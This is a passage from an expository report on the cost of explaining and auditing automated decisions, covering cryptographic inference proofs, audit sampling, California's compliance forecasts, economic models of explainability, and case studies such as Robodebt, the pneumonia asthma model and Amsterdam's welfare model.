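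With a number as small as 23, the bank could easily find false totals that pass the check. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this. They also have to prove that the points come from the committed table, and a neural network involves millions of multiplications and comparisons instead of one addition. This is why proofs take so much longer than predictions.

If Dun & Bradstreet had committed to CK's score when it sent the score to the phone company, a court could have seen at once whether she later received the same one. But even with a proof that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score correctly, she wouldn't have known the reason for it.

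An operator can also refuse to open a commitment, or commit to a meaningless file. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could then punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing contents.

### How long proofs take

The time a proof takes depends on the size of the model and on what the operator wants to prove. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test on a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 gigabytes of memory. A language model took 0.095 seconds to produce 64 tokens, and proving that it had done so correctly took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

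*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another method took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.36 seconds to check it. In the paper's own, much faster method, the operator commits to a record of the model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the parts that the checker asks for. Checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, but the proof is larger, about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

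The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that lighter checks like this one catch an operator that has secretly substituted another model, provided the two models' outputs differ enough for their internal calculations to differ measurably too. They are useful when an operator might save money by running a cheaper model, but unlike a full proof, they don't verify every step of the calculation.

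Other systems shorten part of the work. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a neural network separately, so many computers can work at once. If each of ten layers took ten seconds to prove, ten computers could finish in about ten seconds, but the operator would still use 100 seconds of computing. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a design for models with up to 671 billion parameters in which the proof's size and the time to check it stay constant. That helps the auditor, but the operator may still need a long time to produce the proof.

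*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which deals with audits of how a company trained its language model, separates the computation needed to commit to the finished model from the computation needed for each proof. The company commits once and can reuse that commitment. The paper also reports that the same calculation ran up to 70 times slower when the machine was busy with other users' work, so proving times from different papers are only roughly comparable.

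Proofs that keep the model secret are not yet a routine product for large language models. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none sold them. It puts the delay and computing cost for the largest models at orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

Even at a ratio of 1,560, an operator can afford a proof if the decision is worth enough. If the large machine rents for $10 an hour, a proof that takes 147.7 seconds costs 41 cents, about 2 percent of the $19.50 that the invented lender saves on each decision. Proving all of its million decisions would cost about $410,000 and keep five machines busy for most of the year. Online platforms couldn't prove every decision, because at 245 moderation decisions a second they would need about 36,000 such machines.

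### Proving a sample after the decision

The lender can avoid most of that cost by proving only a random sample of decisions later, since the applicant doesn't need the proof before she gets her answer. The lender commits to the data and result of each decision when it makes it, and an auditor later picks which decisions it must prove. Since the lender can't change its commitments or predict the selection, it has to apply the committed model every time to be sure of passing. If it cheated on 1 percent of decisions, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Proving 500 decisions would take the large machine 20.5 hours and cost $205.

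Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a system that checks whether a model gives favourable results at similar rates to different groups, while keeping the model secret. The client sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to her data, so the operator can't alter her record undetected before the audit. This adds about 0.23 seconds to her wait. The later audit takes an average of 9.7 seconds per query for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters and 0.0058 seconds for one with 130. An earlier system, FairProof, made the client wait about four minutes for a proof with a 130-parameter network. The number of decisions to verify levels off as the total grows, so a large operator's audit takes less time per decision.

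Even 0.23 seconds is too long for a card payment system with a 50-millisecond limit. It would need a faster way to commit to its decisions, but it could generate all the proofs later.

An operator that only has to prove an overall result can combine many cases in one proof. Uddin and colleagues tested this on 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022, proving the difference in approval rates between two groups without revealing the model or the applicants. They split the applications into 32 batches that took less than four seconds each, or about two minutes in total. Proving how closely predicted probabilities matched outcomes took 14.7 seconds per batch. They designed the system around the 2011 US guidance on model risk, which regulators had replaced by the time the paper appeared.

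Uddin and colleagues' prototype chose its sample with a fixed, published code. A real bank that knew the code before committing to its data could arrange for favourable cases to be sampled. They propose drawing the code from an outside source of random numbers, but they haven't built that part.

The software they used also can't handle boosted trees without custom work. *ZKBoost* (2026), which JPMorgan's AI researchers helped prepare, presents the first proof that an operator trained a boosted-tree model correctly on committed data. Its intended uses include fraud and credit risk. The auditor has to take part while the operator produces the proof. A version that anyone could check afterwards would take longer to produce.

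### What a valid proof leaves open

Proving that a bank applied the model it committed to doesn't show that the model is fair or accurate. A model that refuses people for an arbitrary reason, such as being born on a Tuesday, would still pass the check. Kroll and colleagues also distinguish between following a rule consistently and having a good rule.

The bank can also prove, for example, that an applicant's score would stay the same if her recorded gender changed. But the model could still treat women worse by penalising part-time work, if more women than men work part-time. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so technical tools can't guarantee that a model is free of it. Someone has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable before a bank can prove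 that its model produces no others.

A proof about the results also depends on the data. In the mortgage test, a special code in one field was treated as an ordinary number, which distorted the difference between groups that Uddin and colleagues wanted to prove. They found the error because it also disrupted the proving software. They then published their data-cleaning rules so that an examiner can see how the applications were processed before the calculation.

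## The cost of outside audits and compliance work

Even with a cryptographic proof of the calculation, an auditor has to read files, question staff and judge whether the results are acceptable. Most of that work takes about as long for ten thousand decisions as for a million, so it belongs in F, the fixed cost in the formula.

### An audit from scope to correction

Suppose the bank that scored the car-loan applicant hires an outside firm to audit its decision system. The work has six steps.

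| Step | What happens | Who spends time on it | Can it delay a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The bank and the auditor agree on the model version, the period and the standard | Managers, lawyers, auditor | Only if they start late |
| Access | The bank supplies records and a way to run the model | Engineers, privacy staff | Yes, if approvals are slow |
| Sampling | The auditor picks cases at random | Auditor, for a few hours | No |
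| Tests | The auditor reruns scores, reads files and compares groups | Auditor, with loan officers answering questions | Yes, if the rules require an audit first |
| Findings | The auditor drafts a report and the bank responds | Auditor, managers, lawyers | Yes, if they disagree about a serious fault |
| Correction | The bank fixes the faults and the auditor tests again | Engineers, auditor | Yes, and possibly for months |

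The last column applies only to an audit before launch. A bank replacing an older system can keep using the old one until the new one passes, but it then waits longer for the expected savings.

Much of the testing takes little staff time because software can rerun every stored application and check every refusal letter overnight. People have to check what can't be determined from the stored data, such as whether the bank entered the right income or whether a loan officer really considered a gray-band file.

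Cybersecurity audits that California proposed for some businesses would also have to document the business's plan for fixing the weaknesses they identify, including the resources and timetable (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*). A bank that audits its lending decisions this way shouldn't count the whole repair as a cost of auditing, because wrongly refusing good customers was already costing it money.

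### How many files the auditor has to read

Suppose 1 percent of the bank's decisions are wrong. If the auditor picks one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that it is correct. The chance that all of n randomly chosen decisions are correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of meeting at least one error = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 299 decisions this reaches 95 percent. The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions the bank made, because it assumes that total is very large. For smaller totals the auditor needs slightly fewer files.

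| Decisions in the period | Files to read for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 |

Reading 299 files would cost about $15,000 if each file took 20 minutes and the auditor charged $150 an hour, though both of those figures are invented. That is 1.5 cents per decision for a lender that makes a million decisions a year, and about $1.50 for one that makes 10,000.

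If the auditor reads a sample of 299 files and finds no errors, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, but that could still mean thousands of errors in a million decisions. This assumes she recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 80 percent of them, she has to read 373 files without finding an error to be equally confident.

Comparing groups takes larger samples, because the auditor is now estimating a difference between two rates. If n people from each group are in the sample and both approval rates are near 50 percent, the margin of error is

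1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

The 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence. The auditor needs about 4,800 people per group for a margin of two percentage points, and four times as many, about 19,200, for a margin of one point. If approval rates are near 90 percent, about 1,730 people per group are enough for a two-point margin, because rates near 0 or 100 percent vary less by chance.

Nobody has to read 9,600 files to compare approval rates. If the bank knows each applicant's group, software can count every decision in seconds. The sample size affects the cost mainly when someone has to establish a fact by hand. Lenders often don't record an applicant's ethnicity, for example, and Blattner and colleagues had to estimate minority status from names and addresses.

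### What a sample misses

A small sample usually misses rare errors. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, it would harm 100 people among a million applicants, but a sample of 299 has only a 3 percent chance of including a case. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 files.

Errors may also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose the system misreads the credit history of every applicant who recently moved from abroad, and these applicants make up 0.2 percent of applications. The overall error rate would look excellent, and a sample of 299 applications would have a 45 percent chance of including at least one of theirs. The auditor can draw a separate sample from each group she is worried about, but only if she has already thought of that group.

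Some groups are too small for a precise comparison, whatever the budget. If only 600 people from one group applied all year, comparing them with 4,800 others gives a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points when approval rates are near 50 percent. The auditor couldn't tell whether a three-point gap came from the model or from chance. She could combine several years of data if the bank hadn't changed the model over that period.

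Complaints are a cheap way to find faults that random samples miss, because the people harmed may report them. They don't measure the error rate, though, because many people never complain. An auditor could read 299 random files to estimate how common errors are and another 50 disputed files to find out what goes wrong.

### California's forecast

The most detailed official forecast of these costs comes from California. In August 2024 the state's privacy regulator published an assessment by Behnke and colleagues, a group of economists, of proposed rules for businesses that handle personal information. Some of the rules covered automated decisions. Businesses would have to tell people before using a decision system on them, let them opt out in many cases, and explain its use on request. After an adverse decision, they would also have to tell people of their right to an explanation.

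Behnke and colleagues assumed that a software developer would need four to six hours a day for 60 working days to meet these duties. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business in the first year. They expected later years to cost 15 to 30 percent as much.

Behnke and colleagues based the hours on their own understanding of how much the new rules added to existing ones, and on figures that industry experts had given them for other parts of the package, not on measurements at any business. They counted only the added work, so a business that had neglected its earlier duties would pay more than the estimate. The estimate also excludes lost accuracy.

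They also didn't know how many businesses use decision systems, so they calculated the total cost as if 25, 50 or 100 percent of the 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law did. The average of the three results was $835 million for the first year. At the middle of the cost range, the total is about $358 million if a quarter of the businesses use these systems and $1.43 billion if all of them do.

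The $835 million is about a quarter of the package's first-year cost.

| Part of the package | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
| Automated decisions | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million |
| Total, as published | $3.5 billion |

More than half of the $3.5 billion total pays for audits of whether businesses protect personal data from intruders, so the total greatly overstates the cost of explaining or auditing automated decisions. The risk assessments are more relevant, because they require a business to weigh the risks of a use of personal data before it starts. Behnke and colleagues allowed 120 hours for them, or $6,768 per business. They made no assumption about how many assessments each business would need, so the figure could be much too low for a bank with dozens of models.

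Business groups thought the whole forecast was too low. CMC (2024), a report released by the California Chamber of Commerce, called the costs "seriously understated", partly because the economists had counted too few businesses. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) adds that the economists had underestimated the pay of outside auditors and employees. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear these costs, but the criticism about pay is plausible for a bank that hires specialists. An underestimate would matter little to a large lender. Even if the automated-decision rules cost twice the middle estimate, a lender that makes a million decisions a year would pay less than six cents per decision.

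### How a narrower rule cut the forecast

The regulator reduced the expected costs by changing the rules, and the reduction was far larger than any change its critics could have made by correcting the arithmetic. According to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), the May 2025 draft was expected to cut the first-year cost of the whole package by 64 percent and the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83 percent. An 83 percent cut would reduce the $835 million to about $142 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year forecast for the whole package fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

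Much of this saving probably comes from covering fewer decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the regulator changed its definition of automated decision-making to exclude uses with human involvement. A loan officer's decision on a borderline application might then fall outside the rules, even if an automated score influenced her. The regulator also cut several items from the risk assessments and dropped a requirement that an executive certify having reviewed every assessment.

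The new definition gives businesses a reason to add a human reviewer, but for most lenders this would be an expensive way to avoid the rules. At $20 per half-hour review, as in the earlier example, a lender with 1,370 or more applications a year would spend more on reviewing them all than the original middle estimate of about $27,300.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected even to the narrower version. Its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* cites a direct cost of $1.2 billion and argues that the costs outweigh the benefits. That figure also covers the whole package, including the cybersecurity audits. The benefits are no easier to attribute to the automated-decision rules, because Behnke and colleagues put a value mainly on reduced cybercrime and described the benefits of those rules only in words.

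Forecasts from different places can't simply be added together. California lets a business reuse a risk assessment it prepared under another law, such as Colorado's, if it supplies what is missing. A lender that operates in both states would therefore pay for part of the work only once. The European Commission's forecast for the AI Act has another weakness because it dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final text.

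### What operators have actually paid

Nobody can yet compare California's forecast with what businesses spend. The state approved the rules on 23 September 2025, and they began to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025). But the duties for automated decisions start only on 1 January 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and the first cybersecurity audits are due in 2028.

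New York City has more experience with mandatory audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools there have needed an independent bias audit no more than a year old, and must publish a summary of it. The audit mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or gives them high scores. It is much narrower than the six-step audit of a lender, because the auditor doesn't have to check whether any individual was wrongly rejected.

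Few employers have published these summaries. Employers may be ignoring the law, or may have decided it doesn't cover them, since it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Those whose tools produced embarrassing results also have more reason not to publish them. The published audits therefore can't show how most hiring tools perform, and counting them doesn't show what an audit costs. Researchers would need the auditors' fees and the hours that employers' staff spent collecting data to work that out.

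The EU's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report and their response to the auditor's recommendations. The audits cover the company's duties under the Act, including how it moderates content and handles risks from its systems, so a high fee would be poor evidence of what it costs to audit one credit model. The fee would also be spread over many decisions. If a platform made a billion moderation decisions a year, a hypothetical €10 million audit would add one cent to the cost of each.

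### What fixed costs do to small operators

California's middle estimate for the original automated-decision rules plus one risk assessment is about $34,100 in the first year. The table divides the cost by the number of decisions to show how much that number affects the cost of each decision, assuming that later years cost 30 percent as much as the first.

| Decisions a year | First year | Later years |
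|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 cents | 1 cent |
| 100,000 | 34 cents | 10 cents |
| 10,000 | $3.41 | $1.02 |
| 1,000 | $34.11 | $10.23 |

The invented lender saves a gross $19.50 per decision, so compliance would use up the first year's saving only if the lender made fewer than about 1,750 decisions that year. If the lender also needed the $15,000 reading of files, that threshold would rise to roughly 2,500.

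The table probably overstates the difference between large and small operators, because Behnke and colleagues assigned the same hours to every business. A credit union with one points table should need less time than a bank with many models and several computer systems. But some of the work, such as reading the rules and writing a procedure for requests, takes nearly as long for one model as for ten.

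Laws can exempt the smallest operators. California's covers businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, but revenue isn't the only test. On its economic impact form, the California Privacy Protection Agency counts 24,667 businesses that meet the revenue criterion and another 27,659 covered for other reasons, so more than half of the covered businesses could have lower revenue. The agency estimates on the same form that reporting, record keeping and related programming cost a typical business $20,431 a year, far more than a small operator would pay for storage.

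Small lenders can also share the cost of an audit. If 200 of them buy the same scoring model and the seller pays $100,000 for an audit, that is $500 each. California's 2024 proposal similarly allowed a business using software that profiles people by physical or biological traits to review the seller's evaluation instead of doing its own. But a score can work well for the seller's test population and badly for one lender's customers, so each lender would still need to check a sample of its own decisions. The sampling table shows that this isn't much cheaper for a small lender.

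### When audits encourage secrecy

The forecasts assume that operators comply and pay, but some may instead make their systems harder to audit. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, use a mathematical model to work out when operators would benefit from this.

In their model, a company's algorithm may harm the public, which they call misconduct. The company chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how hard to try to prevent misconduct. A regulator chooses how often to audit. The company wants to keep this total as low as possible:

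cost of explainability + cost of compliance + (1 − p) × m × η × fine

Here p is the chance of no misconduct, m is the chance of an audit, and η is the chance that an audit detects misconduct if there is any. Making decisions explainable can reduce accuracy as well as take up developers' time.

Explainability makes compliance cheaper, because the company can find faults in its own algorithm more easily. But it can also raise η, because the regulator can find those faults more easily too. The table gives an invented example with a 50 percent chance of an audit and a fine of $2 million.

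| | Black box | Explainable, same misconduct | Explainable, misconduct mostly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misconduct | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that an audit detects it | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Expected fine | $20,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of explainability | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of internal checks | $50,000 | $20,000 | c |
| Total | $70,000 | $150,000 | $40,000 + c |

If the company would have to leave the misconduct in place, it does better with a black box. It chooses the explainable model only if it can fix most of the misconduct for less than $30,000. But if auditors detect misconduct 60 percent of the time in either kind of model, the black box would cost $170,000 in total, so even the company that fixes nothing would prefer the explainable model.

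Lambin and Raizonville prove this more generally. If explainability doesn't affect how well audits work, audits always encourage companies to invest in it. If it strongly helps the auditor but does little to lower the cost of compliance, companies make their algorithms more opaque than they would without audits. In the extreme case, where a regulator can't detect anything in an ordinary black box, it has no reason to audit and the company has no reason to comply. They suggest that the law should then set a minimum standard of explainability, or even that no audits would be better.

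Making companies disclose how explainable their systems are can help or hurt. A regulator may take an explainable system as a sign of good behaviour and audit less, which rewards the company. Or it may audit the company more, because it is more likely to find violations. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". It is most likely to discourage explainability when fines are small and explanations help auditors a lot but do little to reduce the cost of compliance. A regulator could avoid the problem by committing in advance to an audit schedule that ignores how explainable a system is.

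The conclusions depend on the assumptions that the regulator must prove misconduct and never finds it where there is none. Lambin and Raizonville note that if companies had to prove their innocence, they would have much more reason to make their systems explainable. US lenders are partly in that position because they must give accurate reasons for refusals even when no one suspects them of misconduct. The published version, in *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), keeps the main result and warns that audits may lead to more black boxes. Neither version measures how often companies respond to audits this way.

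How much an opaque model protects a lender from an auditor depends on the kind of misconduct. It gives little protection when the auditor compares approval rates across groups, because she needs only the applicants' data and the decisions. It helps the lender much more when she is checking whether the model uses a proxy for a forbidden variable. Regulators can therefore weaken the incentive to hide by relying on tests of results wherever these would reveal the problem, and demanding access to the model only where they wouldn't.

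### When everyone has to explain

Mandatory explanations could also harm the people who receive them, according to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022). The paper models two companies that compete on price, quality and explanations. The model leaves out the cost of producing explanations, as well as lost accuracy, gaming and copying, so the harm can't come from any of the problems operators usually complain about.

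It comes from competition. Each customer values a product at

V + θ × quality − price − t × (1 − E) × distance

V is what any such product is worth to her, and θ is how much she cares about quality. E is the amount of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Distance is how poorly a company's way of explaining fits her case, and t is how much the poor fit bothers her.

Suppose t is $400 and a customer's distance is 0.25 from lender A and 0.75 from lender B. Without explanations, poor fit costs her $100 at A and $300 at B, so A can charge her up to $200 more than B for the same quality. If both have to explain half of each decision, the costs fall to $50 and $150, and A can charge only $100 more. With full explanations, the difference disappears and she goes to whichever lender is cheaper.

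Lower prices are good for borrowers as long as both lenders survive. But in some of the markets that Mohammadi and colleagues studied, a requirement to explain everything pushes profits below zero, because the companies have already paid for quality. Both companies then leave the market, and customers can use neither. This happens when the two companies explain in different ways and customers choose between them mainly by their explanations. Where customers choose mainly by quality, both companies offer explanations voluntarily, so requiring them adds nothing.

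In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, mandatory explanations usually leave society better off than optional ones, and never worse off, provided the regulator picks the right level. When the companies explain in the same way, that level is full explanation as long as β × t is no more than 4/9, where β measures how steeply the cost of quality rises. Above that, the best level is 4/(9βt). If β × t is 8/9, for example, the regulator should require half of a full explanation. In practice, the regulator would have trouble measuring β or t.

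The model's assumptions also fit a refused loan badly. Every customer buys from one of the two companies, so nobody is turned down, and people compare explanations as a product feature before they choose. A refused applicant wants a reason so that she can correct a mistake or improve her chances. Lenders also differ in their interest rates, fees and willingness to lend, so a clear refusal letter is unlikely to put one out of business. The published version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025), adds accuracy to the model and evaluates policies by what consumers gain. It favours flexible rules over both full transparency and no regulation.

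In the 2022 version, unregulated companies that compete mainly on explanations choose an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36βt), which is about 97 percent when βt is 1. They hold back the rest even though explaining it would be free. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, a company may stay opaque to avoid fines. An operator can therefore have good commercial reasons to resist explaining its decisions even when doing so would cost almost nothing.

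## Errors that explanations and audits catch

Explanations and audits may also produce savings by catching mistakes that software would otherwise repeat. If a decision system misreads a type of payslip, it harms every loan applicant who submits one until somebody notices, whereas a loan officer who misreads a payslip harms one applicant.

### When a check pays for itself

An operator gains from a check when

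chance of a serious fault × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Complaints would probably reveal most faults eventually, so an early check usually prevents only the harm that a fault would have caused between the check and the complaints.

Suppose a software update makes the invented lender's system read weekly pay as monthly pay. The lender refuses 10,000 good customers a year and loses $300 of profit on each, or $250,000 a month. Without a check, complaints would reveal the fault after a year. The lender puts the chance of a fault like this at 10 percent a year. An auditor can read 299 files for $15,000, as in the previous section, and has an 80 percent chance of finding the fault.

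All the figures here and in the table are invented. If the auditor comes once a year, the fault will have been running for six months on average when she checks. Finding it prevents another six months of losses, or $1.5 million. The check is therefore worth 10% × 80% × $1.5 million = $120,000, eight times its cost. The table shows what happens if she comes more often.

| Checks a year | Expected loss avoided | Cost of checks | Net gain |
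|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $15,000 | $105,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $45,000 | $155,000 |
| 12 | $230,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 |
| 52 | $238,000 | $780,000 | −$542,000 |

With three checks a year, the lender gains about 15 cents per decision, almost ten times what it spends on logging and explanations in the earlier example. Weekly checks would leave it more than half a million dollars worse off. A particular audit schedule can therefore waste money even if some auditing pays for itself.

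A lender with 10,000 decisions a year would lose only $30,000 a year to the same fault. An annual check would avoid at most half of that loss, so the lender would at best break even on the $15,000 fee, even if it knew it had a fault. It would do better with a cheaper check, such as reading every complaint.

The lender's calculation also leaves out the applicants' losses. A woman who can't get to work without a car loses much more than the lender's $300. A lender may therefore skip a check that would benefit the public, which is one argument for making some checks compulsory.

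Explanations and records also make complaints quicker to handle. Suppose the lender gets 3,000 complaints a year, and a clerk can settle each one in 15 minutes with the stored inputs and reasons but would need two hours without them. The lender then saves 5,250 hours a year, or $210,000 at $40 an hour. Records also make repairs cheaper, because the lender can search for refused applicants who were paid weekly and scored after the update instead of reopening all 300,000 of the year's refusals.

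### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It began in 2015 and looked for people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme worked:

1. The Department of Human Services took a person's employment income for the whole year from tax records.
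2. It divided this evenly among the year's fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported their income.
5. If they couldn't prove it, it demanded repayment.

The calculation works for someone with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income while he claims benefits. His income for the year is $16,900, or an average of $650 a fortnight. The scheme would count $650 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing, or $8,450 altogether. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income (a rate invented for this example), he receives a demand for $4,225 that he doesn't owe.

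The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Officials could have found the inaccuracy by comparing a few debts with people's payslips. If only one debt in ten was wrong, a random sample of 29 would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong debt.

The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* gives some of the amounts:

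| Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|
| More than A$720 million | Debts claimed unlawfully, in the 2020 settlement |
| A$400 million | Unlawful demands, in the same settlement |
| A$112 million | Compensation in the same settlement |
| A$475 million | Further compensation, after the inquiry uncovered new evidence |
| Up to A$73 million | Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement |

These items add up to about A$1.8 billion, so the official total must include other sums. Much of the total isn't a loss under the formula, because the government was never entitled to the money it refunded or the debts it cancelled. The compensation and the second settlement's legal and administrative costs come to as much as A$660 million. The inquiry's budget of about A$30 million, reported in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, brings the loss to as much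 as A$690 million. If the loss was that large, a review costing A$1 million would have been worthwhile even with a one in 690 chance of stopping the scheme before it started.

That calculation includes only the government's money. The inquiry also found that the scheme pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused at least three suicides.

### Why early warnings didn't stop the scheme

Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, a calculation people could understand without an explanation method. Some officials also knew before the scheme began that the calculation was legally doubtful. The legal magazine LSJ reports that in November 2014 the Department of Social Services received advice that this averaging "did not accord with legislation". The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

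Later checks failed too. In January 2017, after public criticism, the Department of Human Services paused the scheme while it made improvements. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. But according to the Royal Commission, officials had falsely told the Ombudsman that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and had withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown otherwise.

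The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials in the other department while they prepared the proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

People who appealed sometimes won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal rejected the use of averaging in numerous cases, but Robodebt continued until 2019. An operator that corrects only the cases people appeal keeps spending money to fix the same error.

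The formula for the value of a check therefore needs a fourth factor, the chance that someone with the power to fix the fault acts on the result. If this chance is 10 percent, the value of the lender's annual check falls from $120,000 to $12,000, which is less than the check costs. An audit that wrongly clears a system can do harm, because it gives managers a reason to keep using the system. An auditor who obtains the original documents herself and reports to someone outside the department is harder to mislead or ignore.

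### A pneumonia model that looked safe in tests

Readable models can reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They hoped to reduce costs by admitting high-risk patients to hospital and treating the others as outpatients. One of the models produced readable rules, and one rule assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

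The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent such patients home without the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive.

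Testing the model on other past patients wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the ones with asthma had also received intensive care. The rule would have made the predictions more accurate, so removing it could have lowered the model's score.

Neural networks were the most accurate models at the time, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew how to correct it. They still chose logistic regression for use on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk.

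Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem using one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. Their additive model with ten added interactions had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the better of two black boxes. The asthma pattern was visible on a graph, and an expert could remove it or redraw the graph so that asthma raised the risk.

The graphs also showed patterns nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got help sooner. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that researchers in the 1990s missed the chest-pain pattern and a similar one for heart disease because the readable rules didn't include them. Another graph showed a heart rate of zero for 91 percent of patients, because the hospitals had entered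 zero when the rate was normal or hadn't been measured.

The study used old records, so it can't show how many lives the corrections would save. Explanations also catch an error only if someone recognises that the pattern is wrong. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they might not question a misleading pattern that seemed medically plausible.

A lender could make a similar mistake. Suppose its staff phone every borrower with past arrears each month, and the calls lead these borrowers to repay well. A model trained on their records might treat past arrears as a sign of low risk. If the lender then approved more applicants with past arrears and stopped the calls to save money, its losses would rise, even though the model had passed every test on past loans.

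### A six-item score for seizures

Some medical models are short enough for doctors to work out by hand. The 2HELPS2B score estimates seizure risk from the patient's history of seizures and five patterns in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, researchers have validated the score for critically ill patients, including for seizures without convulsions. If the score is surprisingly high, a doctor can see which items raised it and check the recording again, which makes a misread pattern easy to correct.

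A hospital could save money by using the score to decide how long to monitor each patient. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes continuous EEG as laborious and costly, and notes that where resources are limited, monitoring one patient for a long time may leave another without it. If low scores let the hospital stop monitoring four out of ten patients after one hour instead of 24, that would free 92 hours of monitoring.

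A score that predicts seizures well doesn't necessarily save monitoring time, because doctors may keep monitoring low-risk patients as a precaution. To measure the time saved, a hospital would have to compare similar patients treated with and without the score. It would also need to count missed seizures, since stopping monitoring early doesn't help if doctors miss seizures they could have treated.

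### Amsterdam's test of a welfare model

From 2019 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and tested it more thoroughly than many public agencies test their models. A flagged applicant might have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to investigate fewer people, find more applications with errors and save €2.4 million a year.

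Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, the type of additive model that did well in Billa and colleagues' benchmark. It had 15 variables, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the system's effects on privacy and human rights. Staff also received training and instructions on not trusting the model too much.

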